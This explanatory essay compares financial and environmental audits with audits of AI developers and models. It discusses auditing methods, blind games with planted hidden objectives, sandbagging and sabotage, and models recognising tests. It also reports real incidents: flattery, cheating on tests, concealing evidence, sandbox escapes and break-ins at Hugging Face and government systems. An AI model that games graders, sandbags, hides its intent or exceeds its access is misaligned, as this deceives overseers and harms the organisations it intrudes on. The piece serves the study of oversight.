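A second experiment in Gujarat, run at the same time, used teams of retired regulator staff to raise the average number of government inspections from 1.4 to 3.1 per plant per year, without changing who paid for audits. The regulator then cited these plants for violations more than twice as often, but it hardly increased its use of costly penalties, such as cutting off their electricity. Pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, half as much as under the audit reform, and Duflo and colleagues could not rule out chance. These results were preliminary. The researchers suggest that an inspection was too many steps away from a penalty to worry most plants, and that the regulator may already have known about the worst offenders.

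The audit reform was a package, so how much each part contributed is unknown. The researchers argue that each part depended on the others. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would attract business even with occasional re-checks. If nobody re-checked the work, an auditor with a fixed fee could take a bribe on top of it, or keep the fee and invent the figures. In 2015, Gujarat's regulator issued guidelines that require random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

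The experiment is good evidence about auditors who know, or could easily find out, that something is wrong but have a reason to stay quiet. Among the large corporate frauds, that description fits Enron best, and Wirecard and HealthSouth less well. An auditor who accepts a forged bank document in good faith will probably accept it no matter who pays her, although someone who rechecks her work by contacting the bank directly could still find the forgery.

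### What carries over to developers and to models

An audit can deter only people who know it is coming and have something to lose, and the managers of an AI company meet both conditions. Suppose a developer promises that before releasing any new model, it will test the model's ability to help with cyberattacks, and one model is running late. A manager who expects an outside auditor to ask for the test records has a good reason not to skip the test, but only if the manager also expects a penalty for skipping it, such as a delayed release or the loss of a large customer. As in Java, audits could often deter misconduct this way without the auditor ever catching anyone.

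The jobs for relatives in Java suggest a problem with narrow audits of AI developers. If an auditor examines only the tests before public release, a company under pressure may cut corners on the models it uses internally. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company for this sort of reason. Their proposal covers products on sale, internal use of AI, information security and how managers make safety decisions. They also want auditors to set their own criteria rather than only confirm results on tests the company chose.

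The lesson from Gujarat also applies to audits of AI developers, because a developer can choose a lenient auditor as easily as a textile factory can. An auditor who hopes for more work from a developer has a reason to describe a serious problem as a minor one.

By contrast, an output audit improves a model mainly through what the developer does with the findings, because the model's behaviour comes largely from its training. Further training on those findings may remove the fault, or it may teach the model to produce outputs that pass the audit.

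The other half of the defence therefore applies only partly to models. An auditor can confirm that a company has deleted a false invoice from its draft accounts, but a developer that retrains a model because it wrote misleading lease summaries needs fresh evidence that the summaries are now accurate. In the Gujarat re-checks, people who had played no part in the first audit took new measurements. A developer could similarly ask a different lawyer to check new summaries against the leases.

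Deterrence also does little about a fault that nobody chose. If a developer wants accurate summaries but training produces convincing, wrong ones, an audit has no decision to discourage, and someone still has to notice the errors. The evidence from Java and Gujarat is a good reason to think audits are more useful than their share of exposed frauds suggests, but it does not address the pessimists' argument that an output auditor may share the reviewers' blind spots.

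### Who chooses and pays the auditors of AI companies

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a recent attempt to make developer audits normal practice. President Trump and six AI companies signed it on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

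- Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It also tries to make sure that they do not break into other computer systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the external auditor, and is responsible for seeing that the company acts on them.

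The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or set a single method of testing.

Desai (2026), in the November opinion piece *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out the external assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but her description of the gap matches Business Standard's account.

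The accord can be set beside the two systems in Gujarat and the audits of US public companies:

| | Gujarat, existing system | Gujarat, experiment | US public companies | AI companies under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Researchers, at random | Independent directors | Not specified, so probably the company |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | The company | Not specified, so probably the company |
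| Who decides which auditors qualify? | The regulator | The regulator | The PCAOB | Nobody yet |
| Who checks the auditor's work? | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges | The PCAOB | Nobody yet |

On paper, the accord leaves auditors with fewer safeguards than Gujarat's existing system did, and that system routinely produced false reports. AI companies may still do better because they are few and famous, so one that hired an obviously dependent auditor might attract criticism from the press or its customers. The independent board committee could also help if it chose the auditor itself. Independent directors have done this at US public companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms, after which auditors exposed a larger share of known frauds.

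Desai recommends minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts, published methods and independent checks on quality. The Gujarat experiment suggests that qualifications alone would achieve little. Auditors there already had the right degrees and certificates, and they reported accurately once their incentives changed. Independent checks on quality are closer to what the experiment tested.

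Brundage and colleagues go further and propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and people to wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop for a favourable auditor. Governments could encourage companies to take part by requiring audits when they buy AI systems. Some of Brundage's many co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems, so they too have an interest in the field's growth.

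The proposal is less definite about payment. It calls for urgent work on alternatives that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The closest equivalent to the Gujarat reform would be a fund that all developers pay into, with an independent body assigning the auditors. The sums need not be large. In Gujarat, the re-checks cost about $180 per plant per year, and the extra work of a proper audit cost about $400. AI audits would cost far more, but AI developers also spend far more on almost everything else.

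### The internal team

The accord's second layer resembles a company's internal audit department. Internal auditors have some advantages over outsiders because they are present all year and know how the company works. In ACFE's survey, they exposed far more frauds than external auditors did, although most of those were thefts by employees.

An internal team is less effective at investigating the people who run the company. At Wirecard, for example, managers at headquarters took over the internal investigation. The accord's board committee could protect the internal team from this by giving it someone to report to other than the managers it is checking, but only if the team can reach the committee without asking those managers first.

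An internal team might be most useful for output audits. An honest developer wants to know whether its model misleads people, so the team may face less pressure than it would when checking the conduct of senior managers. It could also examine a model long before an outside auditor did. But its members may have helped write the instructions for the original reviewers, or grown used to the model's style, and so could miss the same errors the reviewers missed.

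### Claims that someone else can measure again

The Gujarat reform worked partly because a second team could visit the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the results. Some claims about AI can be checked the same way. If a developer reports that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with a certain kind of cyberattack, another team can repeat the test and see whether the figures agree. An independent body could then reward accurate auditors and drop careless ones, much as the researchers did in Gujarat.

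Other claims are harder to check in this way. A developer might say that its training has not taught a model to mislead reviewers, and an auditor might search carefully and find no evidence otherwise. If a second auditor also finds nothing, both may be right, or both may have missed the same thing. Rewarding auditors for agreeing with each other could even discourage an auditor who notices something unusual from reporting it. Independent auditors would have less reason to hide what they know, but they would still need better ways to check such claims.

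## The case that an AI system is easier to audit than a company

EY had to judge Wirecard mostly by what people chose to send it. It could not replay a year of card payments to see whether the customers existed, or question a manager who had forgotten its earlier questions. An auditor can do something close to both with an AI model, because the developer can copy it, restart it and experiment on it. Optimists about AI audits therefore put little weight on the fraud record.

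### What an auditor can do with a model

An auditor can give a model the same request thousands of times, restarting it each time so that it keeps no memory of earlier attempts. This helps the auditor find rare faults. If a model invents a clause in one of every 1,000 lease summaries, a single summary will almost certainly look fine, but 3,000 summaries have a 95% chance of including at least one invented clause. Someone still has to recognise it, so repetition helps most when a program can check the summaries, for example by searching the lease for each clause they quote. Before releasing Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the AI company Anthropic had AI investigators hold about 3,200 test sessions with the model, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). The investigators could rewind a conversation and try something else. Testing on this scale makes an auditor less likely to look only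 in the wrong place, as Ernst & Young did at HealthSouth.

An auditor can also change one detail of a request and keep the rest the same. If she changes the notice period on page 31 of a lease from three months to six, and the summary still gives it as one month, the summary cannot depend on that clause. This test protects her against false evidence because she doesn't have to judge the summary by how it reads. The same method can expose favouritism. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained some models to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and to treat everyone else normally. An auditor could submit the same draft to such a model twice, once as an Anthropic researcher and once as an employee of another company, and compare the feedback.

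Tasks with known answers also protect against false evidence. A lawyer could write a lease with two conflicting clauses and see whether the model's summary mentions the conflict. In one such test, Anthropic asked Opus 5 to analyse data sets that contained planted flaws or came with code that mishandled the data, and the model reported the problem every time. A developer can test auditors in the same way, by mixing deliberately misleading summaries into an audit sample and counting how many the auditor recognises. The result is an estimate of her chance of recognising a misleading summary, which the pessimists' argument depends on. An audit firm cannot easily measure how many frauds its staff miss.

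However, known answers exist mainly for questions that experts can settle. Nobody can supply the right answer to whether a ten-year research plan will make AI safer, and UK AISI's warning about AI agents doing alignment research concerns work of this kind. Planted errors also measure only how well an auditor finds errors that somebody thought to plant.

Developers can keep a transcript of everything a model writes and search it later for kinds of fault nobody had considered at the time. For Opus 5, Anthropic used AI tools to summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of training. AI models read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person examined the notable claims. The clearest problem was that the model stated answers more confidently than its reasoning justified. In one puzzle about a folded cube, it guessed the answer because the problem looked familiar, then told the user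 that only this option kept the lines consistent. HealthSouth's staff could hide false entries by keeping them below the size that auditors checked. A full archive of transcripts has no such cut-off, though a summary may still leave out something important.

An auditor can also run the same test on a new model and on earlier ones. Anthropic cautions that its audit scores are hard to interpret on their own, because they depend on the choice of scenarios, and are useful mainly for comparing models. UK AISI, for example, gave several Claude models transcripts in which they had already begun to undermine safety research. Opus 5 actively continued doing so in 2 of 1,482 trials (0.1%), compared with 13.6% for Mythos 5, an earlier model. An accountant who compares this year's accounts with last year's can't put last year's managers in this year's situation. A large difference between models suggests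 where an auditor should look, though the comparison will miss any fault they all share.

An auditor with enough access can also examine the computations inside a model, which may reveal something its answers leave out. During internal use, a near-final version of Opus 5 once opened a web page with a command its instructions had forbidden and did not tell the user. Anthropic examined the episode with a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words. The resulting text described the action as "deceptive" and referred to how a grader might see it, although nobody was grading the model. Such translations can be wrong, and the probe that Wen and colleagues tried on models trained to please reviewers did little better than chance.

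None of these methods would have stopped Andersen from approving Enron's accounts, because it already knew enough to refuse. They could help indirectly, because outsiders can repeat a test, much as audits were re-checked in Gujarat. A developer has more to fear from ignoring a fault if a competitor might find and report it. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a free tool for automated audits, which the company ran on 14 leading models. Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's public models in 2025 and published their findings at the same time (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, 2025).

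### Blind tests with a hidden fault

Researchers can test auditors by building a fault into a model and asking them to find it without telling them what it is. In the best-known example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored, and trained it to conceal this objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams of human auditors found it.

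This result is encouraging because a model that has learned to exploit a flawed scorer is close to what pessimists fear. But the game tested only one objective and included no healthy models, so it could not test for false alarms.

Unlike human auditors, an AI agent can play the same auditing game many times without remembering the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that a single agent uncovered the model's hidden objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early guesses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internal activity and a search through its training data were key to success. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on a new one.

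Auditing agents seem to do much better when they know what to look for. Bricken and colleagues built a second agent that wrote tests for a behaviour they had named in advance. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. A third agent, which had to look for anything worrying, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

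Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger test with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They had trained the models not to confess. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Some of the results were:

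| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Needs access to the model's internals? | Runs that found the hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| A helper that wrote many texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| A helper that had the model write the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| A helper that began the model's answers for it | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | No | 30.9% |
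| Changes to internal activity meant to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

Methods that examined or changed the models' internals did worse overall than the best ways of questioning the models. This weakens one of the optimists' favourite arguments, that auditors can look inside an AI system, though the auditing agent's limited skill may partly explain the result. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. A readout of its internal activity pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Trying to make the models more honest backfired because they often reported faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

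Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over the tools, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. These figures are generous, because the agent could make ten guesses and one correct guess counted as success. An auditor who reported ten suspicions to a developer, nine of them wrong, would waste a lot of people's time.

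### False alarms about healthy models

Every model in that test had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates do not measure how often the agent would flag a model without one. Two other blind tests included such models, with very different results.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two models they had not trained to do so. An automated agent tested the five models in about 700 scenarios, and an Anthropic researcher had two hours to identify the saboteurs from the results. He classified all five models correctly. In one transcript, a saboteur was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor but instead disabled its ability to detect anything.

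Working alone, the automated agent reported only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including written statements of their intent to sabotage, but it left this evidence out when it condensed thousands of transcripts into a report. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. All three saboteurs were fairly easy to catch because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained them to hide what they were doing.

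Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set a harder test. A model is sandbagging if it conceals what it can do, for example by deliberately failing a test of dangerous abilities. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three healthy ones with odd habits meant to distract the auditors. After 160 hours, a second team had classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and accusing all three healthy ones. After another 80 hours, in which the auditors could also train the models, they had classified two correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

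One technique worked better than that score suggests. When the researchers trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question, the model recovered its full ability. Models that were not sandbagging sometimes improved too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. But a developer who only wants to know how dangerous a model is can use the technique without knowing whether the model was sandbagging.

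False alarms are a bigger problem when serious faults are rare. Suppose 2% of models have a hidden fault, and an auditor flags 80% of the faulty models and 20% of the healthy ones. Out of 1,000 models, she flags 16 faulty ones and 196 healthy ones, so only about 8% of her alarms are correct. A developer in a hurry would soon have an excuse to ignore her, but would find it much harder to ignore an alarm that comes with a transcript of the model disabling a safety monitor.

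### Planted faults and ordinary ones

These tests all used faults that researchers had planted, and faults that arise from ordinary training may be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues think planted faults may be easier to find, because training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of it. Taylor and colleagues point out that underperformance may be harder to detect when a model is deliberately trained to do it than when it arises by accident. In their game, for example, auditors could not catch the models by reading their plans, because the models did not need to reason about when to underperform.

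A model that has learned from ratings to write convincing lease summaries may have no hidden information to reveal. The success rates from these games are therefore weak evidence about how well audits would detect a model that fools its evaluators, whether those rates are high or low.

The overconfident answers from Opus 5 are more relevant, because nobody planted them. Anthropic found them before release, published the finding and released the model. The audit detected a fairly mild example of the kind of fault that pessimists worry about, but people who tried the model before its release had complained about the same thing. The review could also compare the model's answers with its written reasoning, which would have revealed nothing if both had contained the same mistake.

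### Models that recognise a test

A company's managers know when the auditor is coming and can prepare the records the auditor is likely to request, so auditors vary their procedures. A model usually gets no notice of an audit, but it can sometimes detect from a request that it is being tested.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts of both kinds and asked each model which were which. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

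Those scores probably overstate what models notice when nobody asks them, but their unprompted comments probably understate it. In UK AISI's tests, Opus 5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 9.8% of runs. When AISI showed it pairs of real sessions and synthetic imitations and asked which was which, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for the older Opus 4.7. AISI concluded that it could not be confident the model's good behaviour in the tests would carry over to real use.

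A model can recognise a test without behaving differently, but Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering the internal activity linked to recognising a test changed the models' safety-related behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model so often wrote that it might be in a test.

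Output audits can avoid much of this problem by sampling answers that a model has already given to real users. The model wrote these answers before anyone chose them for checking, so it had no audit to recognise. A developer has far fewer such answers before release, when a warning would be most useful, so it has to make its tests realistic instead. Anthropic started 163 of its Opus 5 scenarios from real sessions that offered good opportunities to undermine the company or its safety work. It has also developed a measure of how easily its audit transcripts can be told apart from real use.

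Whether a model can recognize an audit probably matters less if its training has rewarded output that misleads evaluators than if it is deliberately concealing something. A model that writes convincing but wrong summaries because reviewers liked them should make the same mistakes in an audit as in ordinary use. A model that conceals deliberately is more like a company that tidies its records before the auditor arrives, because it can change its behavior when it recognizes the audit.

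### Written reasoning as evidence

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives auditors evidence that companies rarely provide. The equivalent in a company would be a bookkeeper's notes on what she was thinking as she made each entry.

Reading a model's reasoning can expose a misleading answer. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 had to calculate a company's working capital and choose from a list of options. In its reasoning, it got 3,300, which was not an option. It then guessed that the expected answer was 3,600 and presented that figure as the result of the calculation. According to its reasoning, it left out a detailed breakdown because the numbers would have shown the mismatch. A reviewer who saw only the final answer could easily have accepted it.

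But written reasoning is an incomplete record. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 did not always put into words its awareness of tests or its reasoning about being graded. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier Anthropic assessment, argues that some of the company's conclusions are too confident because reading the text misses any reasoning that the model didn't write down. Taylor and colleagues also note growing awareness that current methods of monitoring models are fragile. An auditor can treat an incriminating passage as strong evidence of a problem, but a clean transcript is much weaker evidence that there is none.

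### Who has the access

The people best placed to use these methods usually work for the company that wants to release the model. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 tests itself. UK AISI received a version of the model before release and could read its reasoning, which is more access than most outsiders get. Li and colleagues designed their benchmark to work without access to a model's internals, because outsiders cannot examine the internals of the leading closed models.

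Outsiders cannot even use some forms of questioning. One of the three most effective techniques in the AuditBench experiments was to write the beginning of a model's answer and let the model continue, but Anthropic does not generally let outside users do this with Opus 4.6 or its newer models. An outside auditor with only ordinary access to a model is therefore closer to EY's position at Wirecard than the optimists suggest.

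The developer's own auditors have better access but may share the model's blind spots. In the Opus 5 audit, the investigators and the judge that scored the results were other Claude models. The critique of the Opus 4.8 assessment warns that models from one family may agree because they share assumptions. In a severe example, the same trick fooled both the AI reviewer and the AI auditor in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

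Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to its internal records and asked it to check a draft of the published assessment for omissions and misrepresentations. Mythos 5 judged the draft honest overall but pointed out that one section understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them, and Anthropic revised the text. An outside auditor would have needed the same records to catch this.

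## How misbehaviour by AI systems has come to light so far

Blind tests measure whether auditors can find a planted fault. A few well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of who first notices faults that nobody planted, how they notice them, and how long it takes.

Some of the cases are evaluator-fooling, in which a model's bad outputs scored well. In others, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) entered systems without permission. An agent can break into a website without misleading any reviewer, so the break-ins are not evidence of how well audits detect evaluator-fooling. They are useful only for showing how developers and others find out that something has gone wrong.

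### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an updated version of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

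One likely cause of the flattery was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests measured sycophancy, although the company's published guidelines for its models discourage it. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with other users'. The small group seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking with the model. Some felt it was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to weigh this vague unease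 against the good test results, and it chose to launch the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had used in training. If users reward flattery, training produces more of it, and the result then scores as an improvement in the test. The expert testing was the closest of these checks to an output audit, and the only one that picked up anything. The testers' warning came in time, but OpenAI overrode it, much as Andersen overrode its own doubters over Enron. OpenAI trusted the wrong evidence, but there is no sign that it was protecting a client or hiding anything.

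*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that users soon complained that the model had become obsequious. By Sunday 27 April, three days after the rollout began, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the old version on Monday.

Users disliked a model that other users had just approved in A/B tests. This may be because users enjoy one compliment but are irritated by the tenth, and an A/B test mostly adds up reactions to separate answers. People using the public version could also compare their experiences. OpenAI accepts that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show the problem.

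Three days is very fast by the standards of corporate fraud detection, but flattery is unusually easy for users to see. A tenant who receives a convincing summary of her lease that misstates the notice period has no reason to complain until the landlord enforces the real one. Users are therefore unlikely to expose that kind of error as quickly, if at all.

### Coding models that cheated on their tests

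METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks before its limited release on 26 June 2026. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

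METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted the cheating as success. METR considers neither figure reliable, and leaving out the tasks on which Sol had cheated gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. Still, an evaluator who missed the cheating would have given an estimate more than twenty times that of an evaluator who caught it and counted it as failure.

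OpenAI had noticed some of this itself. Its assessment, published the same day, acknowledged that the model sometimes cheated (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). An outside evaluator and OpenAI had both detected the problem by the time the first customers received the model. This is probably the best example so far of an audit-based warning that arrived on time.

METR found the cheating reassuring in one respect. Sol had misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI had detected incidents inside the company and told METR about them. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It said it might worry more if a future model cheated much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Some of the incidents OpenAI reported already involved attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence.

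A fall in the number of exposed frauds is ambiguous in the same way, and researchers needed an event like Andersen's collapse to estimate how much fraud stays hidden. METR thinks a similar estimate for AI would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside evaluators do not get in an ordinary pre-release test.

METR also acknowledges limits on its independence. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, so METR advises the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

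In a second example, which OpenAI described in August 2026, an internal model had to recreate a software package during training. The model got hold of the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attempts at this complex sort of cheating became more common during a training run, and the training then reinforced them. OpenAI discovered this only when it searched its old training records after a serious security breach in July.

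The evidence had been in the records all along, including a passage where the model's output questioned whether copying the package was allowed. Although the sequence is roughly what pessimists about audits predict, someone who read the right transcript at the time could have caught the misbehaviour.

The table lists these cases together with the overconfident answers that Anthropic found while auditing Claude Opus 5.

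| Evaluator-fooling | Who noticed first | How | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update flatters users, April 2025 | OpenAI's expert testers, vaguely, then users | Talking with the model | Testers before release; OpenAI was sure three days after the rollout began |
| GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tasks, June 2026 | METR and OpenAI | Tests before release | By the day of the limited release |
| Internal OpenAI model copies software it should rebuild, 2026 | OpenAI | Searching old training records | Not stated, probably weeks or months later |
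| Claude Opus 5 overstates its confidence, July 2026 | Anthropic and early users | Reading training transcripts; ordinary use | Before release |

### Agents in other organisations' systems

The breach that led OpenAI to search its records took place at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and, starting on 11 July, broke into Hugging Face's systems.

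Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its security software, which uses AI models to pick out real signs of trouble from routine activity, flagged it within a few days. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had attacked the company, but it did not know which model was involved or whose it was.

OpenAI worked out its part in the attack only on 20 July, a day after an alert about unusual activity in its own systems. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports from a talk OpenAI gave about the incident that the company asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. That was how OpenAI found out that its own agents were the attackers.

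OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and several cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to the same improvised message board but decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' activity caused an outage. The people handling it did not know about the message board or its significance, so they fixed the immediate weaknesses and the tests resumed.

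The agents' motive connects this case with evaluator-fooling. OpenAI found that most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the continued attacks gained them nothing.

The other cases came to light in quite different ways:

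| Unauthorised action | Who noticed first | How | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents use a forbidden message board, from 12 May 2026 | An OpenAI team | Observing an agent | About two weeks |
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's systems, from 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face | AI-assisted security monitoring | Two to five days, and nine days until OpenAI knew it was responsible |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare statistics portal, 18 June 2026 (US time) | OpenAI | Searching old records | Up to eight weeks |
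| Claude models enter three organisations' systems, from April 2026 | Anthropic | Searching old records | Up to almost four months |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki, 2026 | OpenAI employees, as far as is known | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI agent hacks a New South Wales government system, about the start of October 2026 | OpenAI | Live monitoring | Under 48 hours |

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The company reported it to the responsible agency on 10 September by e-mailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency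 staff opened the e-mail a day and a half later.

The New South Wales case came to light faster because OpenAI had changed its methods by then. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company now monitors models in real time during training and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they should not, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

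### Few victims noticed, and companies decide what to report

In the fraud studies, journalists, short sellers and analysts exposed many cases by studying published accounts. They have much less to work with when investigating AI, because only the developer has the records of what its agents do during training and testing. Victims did not always notice the intrusions either. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

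The public therefore knows about most of these cases because a developer looked for them and chose to report them. The German wiki is the exception. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed that incident only after Reuters had reported it, and unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks.

OpenAI said it had treated the two incidents differently because it regarded the Hugging Face incident as a security breach and the wiki incident as another instance of misbehaviour it had already described in its research. It announced its role in the Hugging Face breach the day after making the connection. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI admitted that neither it nor the rest of the industry has a standard for reporting misbehaviour that appears in training and testing. A public company, by contrast, can't decide for itself whether investors should hear about a misstatement in its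 accounts.

The tables are also a poor guide to how often AI systems misbehave, because they include only the misbehaviour that someone has found. Most of the cases come from two companies. Their models may misbehave more than others', but the companies could equally be searching harder or publishing more. A developer that has never searched its records has nothing to disclose. According to Axios, Meta also said after the Hugging Face attack that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

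Cases of AI systems fooling their evaluators are probably more under-reported than cases of unauthorised access. Unlike a break-in, which has a victim and usually leaves a trace in a security log, a wrong answer that someone found convincing has neither. Ten cases in all are too few to calculate meaningfully what share of cases each kind of discoverer found, which Dyck and colleagues did for fraud.

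### Searching old records after another company's scandal

Anthropic made its disclosure after another company's scandal prompted it to search old records. On 21 July, OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. Two days later, Anthropic began to review 141,006 past test runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day and had found three incidents by the next. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls the review proactive, which is fair because no victim had complained, but it also states that Anthropic began the review in response to OpenAI's announcement.

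The models had been doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional company's computers. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. They attacked real organisations, believing these were part of the exercise. One model continued even after recognising that its target was real, while the newest of the three stopped.

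The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. An auditor who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had a 4% chance of drawing any of the six. To have a 95% chance, she would have needed to read about 55,000. Both figures assume that she would recognise the problem on sight. A search of every record found the incidents in two days, but the kind of sampling financial auditors do would almost certainly have missed them.

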